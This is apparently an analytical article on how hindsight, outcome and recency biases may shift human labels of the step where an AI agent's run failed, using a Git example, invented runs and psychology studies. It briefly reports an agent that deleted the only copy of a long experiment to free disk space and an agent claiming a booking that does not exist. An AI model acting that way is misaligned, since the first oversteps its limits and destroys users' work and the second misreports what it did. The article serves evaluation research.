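# Hindsight bias in human labels of where an AI agent's run went wrong

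## What a failure-point label is and why hindsight might distort it

A failure-point label marks the step at which an AI agent's attempt at a task went wrong. An agent here is a language model that works through software tools. It issues a command, reads the result and chooses the next command, often for dozens of steps without a person directing it. When an attempt fails, someone reads the record and picks a step. That reader usually knows already that the attempt failed, and often how. Psychologists have studied for decades how knowing the outcome affects judgements of earlier decisions. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) counted more than 800 scholarly papers on one such effect, hindsight bias.

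*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a failed attempt that illustrates the difficulty. OpenAI's GPT-5, working in a text terminal, had to build a website and commit it to a Git repository, a folder in which the program Git records changes. The task came from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark that uses automatic tests to determine whether the final result passes.

| Step | What the agent did | What the terminal printed |
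|---|---|---|
| 2 | Searched for the repository and tried to change into its folder | Nothing |
| 6 | Asked Git for the current branch, created a branch and began setting up the site | Nothing |
| 7–22 | Wrote every page of the site in the folder /app | No error |
| 23 | Told Git to stage the finished files | An error: this is not a Git repository |

The change of folder at step 2 had failed, and the agent was still in /app, where it had started. A terminal prints nothing when a folder change works, so the empty output looked normal. The search may have found nothing, which would have reduced the command to "move to the folder you are in", and that succeeds without a message.

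Zhao and colleagues record three steps that a reader might mark as the failure point. They treat step 2, where the agent's false belief about its location began, as the decisive error, meaning the mistake that determined the eventual failure. They treat step 6 as the lock-in, after which they saw no recovery. By then the agent had committed itself to the wrong folder, and it did not question its location again until the end. Step 23, the only step with an error message, is the first observable sign. They use "unrecoverable" to mean only that the agent did not recover, since an agent that located the real repository at step 24 might have copied the finished pages into it. Most labelling schemes allow only one mark, but these candidates lie up to 21 steps apart.

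### Runs, steps and annotators

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "transcript", "trace" and "trajectory" for the complete record of one attempt, including the model's outputs, reasoning, tool calls and intermediate results. "Run" means the same thing. Anthropic separates this record from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the attempt ends. An agent may end by saying it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. Someone reading the run therefore often learns the outcome from a separate test result, which whoever organises the labelling can supply or withhold.

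A step is one numbered entry in the run. Zhao and colleagues treat it as a single turn of the agent, with one piece of reasoning and one action. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also includes the observation, which is whatever the environment sends back, but its annotators judge only the agent's reasoning and action.

This bookkeeping affects the label in the Git run. If the command at step 2 was badly written, the mistake belongs to step 2, but if the command was reasonable and the agent misread the lack of output, the mistake belongs to the reasoning in the next turn. *SearchAuditor* (2026), a study of agents that search for information, has a rule for this case. Annotators mark the step that issued the call if the call itself was wrong, and otherwise the first step that misinterpreted the result. Without such a rule,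 two careful readers could agree completely about what happened and still give labels that differ by one step.

An annotator is the person who reads the run and records the label. Many annotators now start from labels drafted by a language model. For *Failure as a Process*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 proposed labels with supporting evidence, and two people then reviewed each failed run and decided every label. In other cases, a language model does all the labeling, and researchers call it an LLM judge.

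Annotators often work backward from the failure. The protocol in *CodeTracer* (2026), another study of coding agents, has the annotator start from the failing test output, find the step that produced the error, ask what earlier decision led to it, and repeat. This is a sensible way to find a cause, but the annotator reads every earlier step already knowing what it led to.

### What people use the labels for

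The oldest use of these labels is debugging. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual cycle, in which developers test a system, trace each failure by hand to the component responsible, change that component and test again. The label influences which repair they make. If the Git run is labeled "step 23", a developer might teach the agent to create a new repository whenever Git reports that there is none, which would make the original mistake harder to find. A developer who reads "step 2" would instead have the agent check its location after changing folders.

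Similarly, software that restarts an agent partway through a failing run acts too late if it restarts at the symptom, as Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*. They used repeated restarts to estimate where a fresh start was worth more than carrying on. Restarting there raised the expected success rate from 0.44 to 0.57, while restarting at the step an LLM judge had named lowered it slightly.

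Labels also serve as the answer key for benchmarks that test automatic diagnosis. Researchers want models to do this work because reading runs by hand is slow. The three experts who worked for Zhang and colleagues spent about 84 hours in total on 184 failures. The best method that Zhang and colleagues tried found the labelled step in 14.2% of cases. On Traverse, a larger benchmark built by Rahman and colleagues, the strongest of six recent models found the first mistake in 26.8% of software-engineering runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs. These scores measure agreement with annotators, so if the annotators had marked step 23 in the Git run, a model that answered "step 2" would be marked wrong.

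The third use is training, where the harm from a misplaced label is hard to see. GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, gives every step of a run the same share of credit or blame, so the sensible steps of a failed run are penalised along with the bad one. Newer methods try to concentrate the blame on particular steps. *My FAULT* (2026) presents one such method and checks it on 300 failed runs by measuring how far the most heavily penalised step is from the decisive error marked by an LLM judge. If the penalty in the Git run had landed on step 23, training would have discouraged the agent from staging its files, even though that was a good command that happened to expose an earlier mistake.

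Some uses of these labels don't require the exact step. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, on human first-mistake labels and used it to choose the best of several candidate runs, which raised success on Terminal-Bench from 81.8% to 90.2%. This is good evidence that the labels carry information, but weaker evidence that they mark the right step, because choosing between whole runs mostly requires knowing that one of them contains a serious mistake. Rahman and colleagues also want such labels for safety audits, where the run may not have failed. In one of their examples, an agent short of disk space deleted the only copy of a long experiment, and the task still counted as solved.

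### Three effects that could move the mark

Hindsight bias is the belief that an event was more predictable than it seemed before it happened. Roese and Vohs illustrate it with a malpractice suit against a physician who missed a tumour in an X-ray that looks fine to the unaided eye. A second physician, who has seen a later X-ray in which the tumour is unmistakable, testifies that the first physician should have spotted it. The empty output at step 2 is like the first X-ray. The command also prints nothing when it works, so the output looks normal to someone reading the run forwards, but someone who has seen step 23 sees it as a warning that the agent ignored.

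This can pull the mark earlier. Rahman and colleagues told their annotators to count a step as an error only if it was wrong on the evidence available at that point, "and not in hindsight". By that standard, step 2 is debatable. Step 6 looks worse, because Git normally prints a line when it creates a branch and an error when it cannot. Getting no output there (if the published figure shows the output in full) was therefore a better clue that something was wrong than getting no output after a change of folder. An annotator who feels that the failure was obvious all along will overlook this difference and mark step 2.

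Labelers can use the outcome without being biased. Roese and Vohs consider knowledge gained afterwards appropriate for guiding present and future action, but misleading for judging what someone could have known earlier. Labelers identifying the step that caused the failure may use everything in the run, including the ending. Using the outcome becomes a problem when they must judge what was reasonable at the time, or when the labeling rule does not specify which of the two judgments to make.

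Outcome bias is the tendency to judge the same decision worse because it turned out badly. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), people read about medical decisions and monetary gambles along with their results, and rated the thinking behind them. The results affected their ratings even though they understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had had. Unlike hindsight bias, outcome bias doesn't require believing that the result was foreseeable. An annotator may accept that the agent could not have known about the failed change of folder and still think less of a command they wouldn't have remarked on if the run had passed.

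The direction of hindsight bias is harder to predict, because knowing that a run failed can make every step look worse. If annotators must mark the earliest mistake, a lower bar for "mistake" tends to move the label to a minor flaw near the start. If they must mark the most serious one, the label may move towards the step closest to the damage. Zhang and colleagues used a mixed rule in which annotators first chose the agent that had made the most serious mistake, with "some subjectivity" allowed, and then chose a step by that agent.

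The recency effect is the tendency to pick the later of several events as the cause. Reuter, Kirfel and colleagues (2014), in *The good, the bad, and the timely*, found it in a story about two employees who log in to the same computer one after the other and together trigger a fault. Both employees did the same thing, but people who named only one as the cause tended to name the second. If the effect carries over to the Git run, it would shift the label towards step 23.

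This may not carry over to the agent's run, because the two employees acted independently, whereas almost everything the agent did after step 2 rested on the mistaken belief it had formed there. Reuter and colleagues cite earlier work in which people judging a dependent chain, like a row of dominoes, picked the first event. An annotator in a hurry may stop at step 23 because it holds the only error message in the run, whatever its position. In most runs the visible symptom also comes late, so we can't tell from a late label alone whether recency or visibility produced it.

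### The question in testable form

"Do annotators suffer from hindsight bias?" is too vague to test because the three effects can push labels in opposite directions. It helps to ask separately whether labels fall later than a reference step and whether knowing the outcome makes them fall later than they otherwise would.

The first needs a reference that does not depend on another reader's opinion. Shen and colleagues, who describe a label as "a judgment about a text, made in hindsight", obtained one by experiment. They restored failed runs to earlier states, let the agent continue many times from each, and counted how often it succeeded. The agent lost the task at the step where the success rate drops most. Subtracting that step from the labelled step gives an offset, which is positive if the label is late. If step 2 is the reference for the Git run, a label on step 23 is 21 steps late. The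 average offset can mislead, because it could be near zero even if hindsight pulled half the labels too early and error messages pulled the other half too late.

Roese and Vohs describe a design for hindsight research generally that suits the second question. Two groups judge the same case, only one of them learns how it ended, and the difference between the groups' judgments measures the bias. Comparing labels with the reference step cannot replace this design, because labels can be late for reasons other than hindsight. Shen and colleagues had one person with a software-engineering background label 30 failed runs, mixed with 10 successful ones, without being told the outcomes. That person named a step in 23 of the failed runs, and 18 of those steps came after the measured drop. There was only one annotator, and many of the measured drops are based on modest numbers of restarts, but the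 result shows that labels can be late even when the annotator hasn't been told the outcome.

It does not quite show that they occur without outcome knowledge, since annotators can infer the outcome from a run full of error messages. In the Git run, the only sure way to hide the failure is to cut the record before step 23, but then no annotator can mark step 23. The group that did not know the outcome would therefore produce earlier labels even if hindsight had no effect on the other group. In a fair test, both groups must see the same steps and differ only in what they are told about the outcome.

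## Deciding which step the label should name

The Git run had three candidate failure points. An invented run can have six, each at a different step. An agent must copy 41 invoices to a new server and then give up its access to the old one, where a scheduled job will delete the originals. At step 1 the agent lists the folder and notes "40 files", a number it never uses. At step 3 it copies only the PDF files, although the list shows three invoices in another format. At step 4 it begins to compare the two folders, but at step 5 it abandons the comparison for good and records the copying as complete. It gives up its access at step 8, the job deletes the old folder during step 9, and at step 10 a count on the new server shows 38 files.

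| Target | Definition | Step |
|---|---|---|
| First mistake | The earliest step that was wrong on the evidence available at the time, whether or not it mattered | 1 |
| Earliest decisive error | The earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success | 3 |
| Lock-in | The step after which this agent no longer recovers | 5 |
| Last chance to recover | The last step at which a different action could still have saved the task | 8 |
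| Harm | The step at which the damage happens | 9 |
| First visible sign | The first step at which the environment's output shows that something is wrong | 10 |

Lock-in is easy to confuse with the last chance, which depends on what the agent could still have done rather than on what it did. At step 5 this agent stopped looking, but it could have copied the three missing invoices at any point up to step 8. The order of the six can also change. Zhao and colleagues point out that a visible sign may come before lock-in, as when an agent reads an error message and carries on. Some runs have no harmful step, because a wrong answer to a question does no damage until somebody acts on it.

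### The Who&When formula

Zhang and colleagues gave the decisive error a formal definition for Who&When, their collection of labelled failures, and several later benchmarks have adopted it. Call the failed run τ, and let Z be 1 for a run that fails and 0 for a run that succeeds. Take a mistake at step t, leave everything before it unchanged, and replace the action at t with a correct one. Call the resulting run τ(t). The mistake is decisive if

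Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(t)) = 0.

When several mistakes pass this test, the label goes to the earliest:

t* = the smallest t for which Z(τ(t)) = 0.

The formula's result depends on what happens after the replaced step. Zhang and colleagues write that the later actions "are adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Read literally, this corrects every later mistake too, so the modified run succeeds whenever success was still possible just before step t, however trivial the mistake at t was. In the invoice run, a correct count at step 1 followed by nine flawless steps ends in success, so the harmless miscount is labeled decisive. A mistake that the agent repaired a moment later would also count as decisive. The formula therefore always returns the first mistake, unless bad luck has already made the task hopeless.

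An annotator who marks a wrong final answer has also named a step that fits the definition of a decisive error, because replacing it with the right answer makes the run succeed and there are no later actions to adjust. The earliest-step rule, however, usually gives the label to an earlier step. The formula also does not define a "correct" replacement, and the right answer may be one that the agent had no means of finding.

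Zhang and colleagues almost certainly did not mean the literal reading, since they also say that not every mistake in a run leads to failure. Later papers restate the definition in similar words that can select different steps. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) has the rest of the run "unfold correctly", which keeps the problem with the literal reading. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has it "unfold accordingly", which allows for the agent making another mistake. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) drops the replacement test and uses the earliest incorrect action "contributing to the system failure".

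A more useful reading lets the same agent continue after the correction, with all its usual weaknesses. Language models choose their actions partly at random, so the result is a probability, and the yes-or-no indicator becomes a difference:

effect(t) = P(success | corrected action at t) − P(success | original action at t).

The second term needs a placebo rerun, in which the agent repeats its original action at t and then continues. Suppose the invoice agent, restarted from step 1, succeeds 60% of the time whether its count is right or wrong, because it doesn't always forget the other file format. The miscount then has no effect, but without the placebo, the 60% would look like proof that it was decisive. If correcting step 3 raises success from 5% to 80%, the effect there is 75 percentage points.

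This reading has its own problems. Someone must decide how large an effect has to be, and whether to label the earliest step with a large effect or the step with the largest. The label also depends on the agent. A more careful agent might have finished the comparison at step 4 and rescued the run, which would make step 3 less decisive, while a weak agent might fail even with step 3 corrected. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran into this last problem in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* when they used reruns to check suspected steps. A correction often did not guarantee success over a long run, so they looked for signs of improvement in only the next three steps.

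Annotators seldom run these replacements. *Artifact-to-Capability* (2026) notes that the people who labelled Who&When worked by inspecting logs, so they only imagined the replacement. Their guideline, which starts from the agent with the most serious mistake, can also conflict with the formula. If one agent makes a decisive error at step 3 and another makes a worse one at step 8, the formula gives step 3 and the guideline gives step 8.

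### Repair, inevitability and foreseeability

*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the one behind Who&When) assigns the label to the earliest step that introduces a decisive error relevant to the failure and still unrepaired at the end of the run. Steps that only carry out, pass on or reveal an existing error do not count. If one agent gives another an instruction that already contains the error, and the recipient simply follows it, the label goes to the instruction. The recipient gets the label only if it departs from the instruction or adds a new error.

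In one run in the benchmark, a travel-planning agent treats nightly lodging prices as totals for two nights. The label is step 73, where the misreading first appears in the record. Later checks don't correct the lodging total, though one corrects a separate mistake in the budget for food and activities. Under this rule, the label stays on the step that introduced an error even when a later check misses it.

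TraceElephant, the benchmark that Chen and colleagues built, can give the opposite answer. Its target is the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable:

t* = the smallest t such that every feasible continuation after step t fails.

If a component had the explicit job of catching the error and missed it, Chen and colleagues label that component's step, because the system could still have recovered until then. In the travel run, this would move the label from step 73 to a later check, provided the component doing that check was responsible for checking prices. LongRCA Bench labels the step where the error began, while TraceElephant labels the safeguard that failed to catch it. A developer may want to know both, but a single step number can't identify both.

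The word "feasible" also needs a definition. If it covers anything the agent could conceivably do, failure seldom becomes inevitable before an irreversible action or the end of the run, so the label in the invoice run is step 8. If it covers only what this agent was likely to do, the label moves back towards step 5. *SearchAuditor* rules out the later label in its instructions because almost every failed run could in principle have been rescued later. Its label marks where the wrong path began, "not the last chance to fix it".

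Qi and colleagues add a condition about the information the agent had. In their diagnostic system, TRAJDEBUG, a language model examines a failed run in stages. The last stage's prompt tells the model to prefer the first step at which the agent had "enough reasonable information to proceed correctly" and still introduced the error. An earlier, stricter prompt tells it to label a wrong commitment as the error only if the evidence against it was already visible in the run. If the evidence appeared later, the label moves to the step where the agent persisted despite it. If the agent never persisted, the original step counts as exploration and is excluded.

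Of these three rules, only the one in the TRAJDEBUG prompts asks what the agent could have foreseen. LongRCA Bench asks where an error came from and whether it lasted, and TraceElephant asks what was still possible. The ending of the run is legitimate evidence for both. An annotator may judge either badly, but a rerun could in principle show the mistake. No rerun can establish whether an empty line of output should have worried the agent at the time. That takes a judgement about how the evidence looked before the outcome was known, which is the judgement that hindsight bias distorts. (Rahman and colleagues' rule against judging in hindsight has the same exposure.)

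Annotators may still consider foreseeability when a rule leaves it out, because most of these definitions begin with a "mistake" or an "error", words people commonly use for things somebody should have avoided. An annotator who follows LongRCA Bench's definition may pass over a step because the agent "couldn't have known", or mark one because it "should have known". A guideline can prevent this by stating that an error means any action that did not serve the task, however sensible it looked. A team that wants to assign blame should ask about foreseeability in a separate question.

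Even a single project can use two different criteria. The TRAJDEBUG prompts require foreseeability, but Qi and colleagues had their human annotators apply the Who&When definition. A model could therefore follow its prompt perfectly and still name a different step from the annotators.

### Four hard cases

The table applies four rules to short invented runs. Numbers in brackets are steps. The second column uses the reading in which the same agent continues after one correction.

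| Run | Same agent continues | LongRCA Bench | TraceElephant | TRAJDEBUG prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission: the agent cancels an order (3), says a colleague will issue the refund it could have issued itself (5), answers small questions (6–7) and ends the chat (8) | 5 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Repaired error: the agent edits the wrong file (2), undoes the edit (4), rounds totals to whole euros although the task asks for cents (7) and submits (9) | 7 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
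| Two sufficient errors: the agent books a non-refundable flight for the wrong date (2) and a non-refundable hotel above the budget (5) | None | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Lost gamble: the agent may download one file, chooses the server that the manual recommends (3) and gets an outdated copy | 3 | Unclear | 3 | None |

In the omission, none of the agent's actions made the refund impossible. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, say that an omission has no decisive step, because they use the term only for an action that makes the goal unreachable. To find such an action, they test after each change the agent makes to a database whether the reference solution can still produce the right final state. Most of the failures in their customer-service runs have no such action. For those, they label the point where the agent gave up, defined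 as the hand-off to a human or, if there was none, the last step where the agent used a tool.

That convention is workable, but it can put the label on a correct step. If the agent in the table had said goodbye without mentioning a colleague, its last use of a tool would have been the cancellation at step 3, which it carried out correctly. An omission can also begin in a plan. Under the TRAJDEBUG prompts, a plan that permanently drops something the task requires is an error, so a plan at step 1 that left out the refund would get the label. Annotators need a rule for choosing among the plan, the moment the agent gave up and the end of the run, because all three are defensible.

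Repaired errors are common. Qi and colleagues had three annotators mark every local error in 50 failed runs, and they found 381, or 7.6 per run. The agents later repaired 62% of the errors other than the one critical error in each run. Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful runs also recovered from at least one error. A definition that allows the label to name a repaired error will often select one that had little to do with the failure.

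Even a successful repair can use up steps the agent needs later. Suppose the agent in the table had needed most of its allotted steps to undo the edit at step 2, and then ran out before it could check its rounding. LongRCA Bench would exclude the first error because the agent fixed it. TRAJDEBUG keeps an error as a candidate if the repair took more than half of the run, and then tests whether the lost steps plausibly prevented the agent from avoiding the later failure. The 50% threshold is arbitrary, but it seems right to consider how many steps a repair took, since an agent with a fixed number of steps can fail because of a mistake it fully corrected.

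A test that corrects one step at a time finds no decisive error in the run with the two bookings, although the run contains two obvious errors. If only the flight is corrected, the agent still books the expensive hotel and fails, and if only the hotel is corrected, it still has the wrong flight. The awkward phrase in the Who&When definition helps here. If step 2 is corrected and every later action becomes correct too, both problems disappear, and step 2 counts as decisive. This may be why Zhang and colleagues included the phrase, but it also makes harmless and repaired errors count as decisive.

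A better solution is to find the smallest set of corrections that produces a success and label every step in it. If the format allows only one label, it can go on the earliest of those steps. LongRCA Bench leads to the same step in the table if both bookings count as decisive errors. Such cases may not be rare, because about two non-critical errors per run persisted to the end in the runs that Qi and colleagues examined. Their count does not show how many of those errors could have caused failure alone.

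In the lost gamble, the agent had one download and followed the manual. The other server would have worked, so the choice at step 3 caused the failure, and TraceElephant would label that step without implying a mistake. Under a definition based on a "mistake", the annotator must decide whether a sensible choice becomes one because it turned out badly. Calling it a mistake for that reason is outcome bias. The TRAJDEBUG prompts should produce no label, because nothing in the run gave a reason to avoid the recommended server, yet the final prompt still requires a step number. The Who&When guideline also requires annotators to choose one agent even when none made an obvious mistake.

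If labelers must name a mistake in such cases, they may find fault just because the form has a space for it. A "no mistake" option would avoid this, and a separate field for the cause could still record step 3. Developers would want that information because it might lead them to allow a second download or correct the manual.

### The objection that one step is not enough

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) criticizes benchmarks more generally for assuming a single root cause, when failures in multi-agent systems often have more than one plausible explanation. Its benchmark, MP-Bench, keeps several perspectives on each failure. The researchers conclude that language models scored poorly on earlier tests largely because of how those tests were designed.

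*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an extreme form, "diffuse causation", in which harm emerges from the interaction of "many individually reasonable actions". For example, five purchasing agents might each order a sensible reserve of the same part and together exceed the company's credit limit. Cancelling any one order might have prevented the failure, but no single order stands out as the error. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* would attribute such a failure only to the agents as a group.

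One alternative is to mark every error, as in *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), which published 148 runs with errors marked by type. This preserves information that a single label discards and suits a developer who wants to know which kinds of error an agent tends to make. It is less helpful to someone who must decide what to fix first, particularly if most of the marked errors were repaired. *DCFA* (2026), which presents a method for finding the decisive error, defends this narrower target as "the most actionable point for repairing task failure".

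The objection combines two problems that need different solutions. Annotators may disagree because the rule is vague, as when one marks the planner's wrong instruction and another marks the checker that missed it. A more exact rule would help them agree. In the purchasing example, a more exact rule would only make them agree on an arbitrary choice, and the accurate label is a set of steps or "no single step". Marking more errors does not remove the biases, because someone must decide whether each additional one was a mistake, and that person usually knows how the run ended.

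Most labelling projects can reasonably keep a single step as the main label if annotators can also answer "none" or "several". Zhao and colleagues use separate fields for the decisive error, lock-in and first visible sign, which is a good model because annotators can record a late event without moving the decisive-error label to it.

### When a late label answers a different question

In the invoice run, an annotator who marks step 8 is five steps late if the reference is the earliest decisive error. Dividing by the run's ten steps gives a signed offset of +0.5. But step 8 is correct if the annotator was looking for the last chance to recover. If half of a team interprets "where it went wrong" as that last chance, the average label will be late even if nobody's judgement is affected by hindsight, outcome bias or recency.

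Whether the label should name the first visible error also depends on its purpose. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that blaming the last visible error "confuses detection with cause". That is a fair criticism of a label meant to guide a repair. But the first visible error is a sensible target for designing an alarm, because it shows when a monitor that reads only the environment's output could first have raised one. For restart software, the relevant step is the last one from which the run could have recovered, and for a safety audit it may be the one where the harm occurred.

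An offset is hard to interpret unless the labels and the reference share a definition. Comparing a TraceElephant label with a LongRCA Bench label on the same run would often give a positive offset because their definitions differ. As a simple check, annotators can record the last chance and the first visible sign in separate fields. If an annotator's late "decisive error" repeatedly matches the step they recorded as the last chance, they probably misunderstood the question, and a clearer instruction may fix the problem. Labels that are still late after the instruction is clarified are more likely to reflect bias.

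## What knowing the outcome does to a judgement of a past decision

Hindsight bias and outcome bias can each lower someone's opinion of a past decision. Baron and Hershey point out that both can distort the same judgement, so separating them takes different experiments. Researchers measure hindsight bias by asking people how probable the result was, and outcome bias by telling people the probability and varying only the result.

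### How likely the ending seemed

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the standard design for studying hindsight bias. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words, such as one on the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence that gave a different ending to the war for each group, so three of the four endings were false. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the passage.

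Students who had read no ending gave a British victory a probability of 33.8% on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%. False endings also raised estimates. Reading that the Gurkhas had won raised the estimate for a Gurkha victory from 21.3% to 38.4%. Across four events, students rated the stated ending more likely in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Only 2.1% of those who had read an ending treated it as certain by giving it 100%.

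The ending also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentions that British officers became cautious only after some sharp defeats. On a seven-point scale of relevance, students rated this fact 4.28 when given no ending, 5.78 after reading of a British victory and 4.11 after reading of a Gurkha victory. The empty output at step 2 of the Git run could likewise seem more important to a labeller who knows how the run ended.

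Fischhoff then asked 80 students who knew an ending to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their estimates for that ending were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who hadn't known it. Another 94 students guessed how people who did not know the ending had answered. Those who knew it guessed 8.7 points higher than those who didn't. This last task resembles judging whether an agent could have seen a failure coming, because the annotator must set aside something the agent did not know.

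Fischhoff suggested, as one explanation, that people who know the outcome reason backwards from it and so overlook the other ways things could have gone, much as solving a maze backwards hides the wrong turns. Annotators who follow the *CodeTracer* protocol also work backwards, so they might be especially prone to this bias. Fischhoff did not test the explanation, so it is only a reason to check whether they are.

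These results are also less secure than their fame suggests. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the work, one of which succeeded. In that one, Chen and colleagues (2021; not the group that built TraceElephant) repeated the "answer as if you hadn't known" experiment with 890 people. A preregistered attempt by Seda and colleagues (2025) failed. Annotators' estimates may therefore not shift by ten points, and some tasks may produce no shift at all.

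Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, used a task closer to labelling, because people had to give a verdict on whether a city should pay for bridge tenders over the winter as a precaution against flooding. Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023) reports that 24% of those who judged beforehand wanted the city to hire them. Among those who judged as jurors after a flood, 56.9% said the city should have. The jurors also gave higher estimates of the chance of a flood, which points to hindsight bias, but some may have judged the city more harshly because of the damage. The experiment can't determine how much of the 33-point gap is due to each. It does suggest that a modest change in how likely something seems can change many verdicts when people are close to undecided.

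### Which parts of hindsight bias can affect an annotator

Roese and Vohs divide hindsight bias into three components: misremembering one's own earlier prediction, believing that the result was inevitable, and believing that it was foreseeable. Fischhoff gives an example of the first. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, people estimated the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. When they were later asked to recall their estimates, they overstated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened.

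An annotator who opens a run already marked "failed" has no earlier prediction to misremember, so only the other two components of hindsight bias can affect their judgement. Memory matters when the annotator reads the run and forms an opinion, but doesn't write it down before learning the result.

Hindsight can make a failure seem inevitable or foreseeable, and these two impressions can bias different labels. In TraceElephant, annotators mark the step at which failure became inevitable, and an annotator who feels that the run was doomed from the start may mark that step too early. The impression that the failure was foreseeable is more likely to bias labels that depend on whether a step was wrong given the evidence available at the time. An annotator can think that a failure was inevitable without thinking that the agent could have known, as in the lost gamble with the outdated download.

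### The same decision with a different result

In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decided to perform a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, although 8% of patients die from it. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Each student rated both versions, and many said they remembered and repeated their first answer, which probably made the difference smaller.

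Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated this case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. When the physician made the decision, the gap grew to 1.36 points, or 1.1 standard deviations, which is large for an experiment of this kind. The gap was 0.86 points when the patient decided for himself.

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, included a similar question in a survey of 2,058 Americans.

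| Study of the physician's decision | People | Stated risk of death, success / failure version | Rating after success | Rating after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baron and Hershey | 20 | 8% / 8% | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Aiyer and colleagues | 345 | 8% / 8% | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Toubia and colleagues | 2,058 | 8% / 2% | 1.66 | 0.88 |

The survey is not an exact replication, because the patient who died had faced a lower risk than the one who lived. People still gave the safer decision the worse rating, and the gap would probably have been larger if the risks had been equal. The same people answered again about four weeks later and gave similar ratings (1.64 and 1.04).

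The average ratings in the two large samples stayed above zero even after a failure, so most people did not call the decision wrong. But they disagreed more after a failure than after a success. In the replication by Aiyer and colleagues, the standard deviation of the ratings for the physician was 1.55 after failure and 0.84 after success. If annotators react in the same way, they will think less of the agent and agree with each other less when they know that a run failed. None of these experiments included a group that heard no result, so the gap between ratings after success and after failure may come partly from success making a decision look better. If so, annotators who read only failed runs would show a smaller effect than the table suggests.

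People also differ over whether the result should count. Baron and Hershey asked eight of their students, and seven said it should not, yet those seven still gave higher ratings after successes. Participants in the replication mostly thought it should count, with an average answer of about 4.3 on a scale from 1 to 5. Only 44 people said it should not, and even their ratings were 0.75 points lower after a failure. Some of what looks like bias in an annotator may therefore come from a belief that the outcome should count. A guideline can at least contradict that belief, though this won't be enough to remove the effect for everyone.

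Participants in the replication rated the decision-maker as slightly less responsible after a failure (5.51 out of 7, against 6.01 after a success), although they thought the decision was worse. The same annotator may therefore give different answers to "Which step was responsible?" and "Which step was a mistake?"

Learning what would have happened under a different choice can have a similar effect. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, a man took a sure $200 instead of an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his choice 15.1 if they learned that the gamble would have paid nothing, and 9.3 if they learned that it would have paid $300. A rerun gives an annotator the same kind of information. If the annotator learns that a different command would have saved the run, the original command could look careless, even if the agent had no reason to prefer the other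 one.

Experts also show outcome bias. In 1991, Caplan, Posner and Cheney gave anaesthetists descriptions of identical care that differed only in whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent. The anaesthetists were less likely to call the care appropriate when the injury was permanent. Aiyer and colleagues mention later work suggesting that seniority weakens outcome bias, so experienced engineers may be less affected than the students and online participants in most of these experiments.

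### When a bad result is fair evidence

It can be rational to think worse of a decision because it failed. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, criticises courts for not considering systematically what an outcome may reveal about the earlier risk or the quality of the decision. Bayes' rule shows how much it can reveal:

odds(careless | failure) = odds(careless) × P(failure | careless) / P(failure | careful).

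The outcome of a command can be good evidence of whether the command was careless. Suppose an annotator cannot tell whether a command was careless, but believes that 30% of such commands are careless. Suppose also that careless commands fail 60% of the time and careful ones 10%. The annotator should then put the chance of carelessness at 72% after a failure and 16% after a success.

Baron and Hershey accept this reasoning, but only where the decision-maker may have known something that the judge does not, which they call "Actor Information". Their experiments try to rule this out by giving the judge everything relevant that the decision-maker knew. If the physician knew only that 8% of patients die, the judge learns nothing more about the decision from this patient's death.

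Participants might not have believed that the physician knew so little. They had less reason to doubt this kind of claim in the experiment with monetary gambles, because a fair roulette wheel determined the results and the instructions said the person choosing had no extra information. Students still rated winning choices about 10 points higher than the same choices when they lost, on the scale from −30 to 30.

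In another experiment, judging a decision by its result led many students to the wrong conclusion. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine that a classmate was drawing cards for both of them, with a red card winning each of them $20. One deck had equal numbers of red and black cards, and nobody knew the mix in the other. In two versions, the classmate tried the unknown deck first and then switched. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck has more black cards than red, but not after a red one, so the classmate who lost had decided better than the one who won. Yet of the 29 students who read about the loser, 12 became less willing to let the classmate choose for them and 3 became more willing. Of the 29 who read about the winner, 13 became more willing and 1 became less willing.

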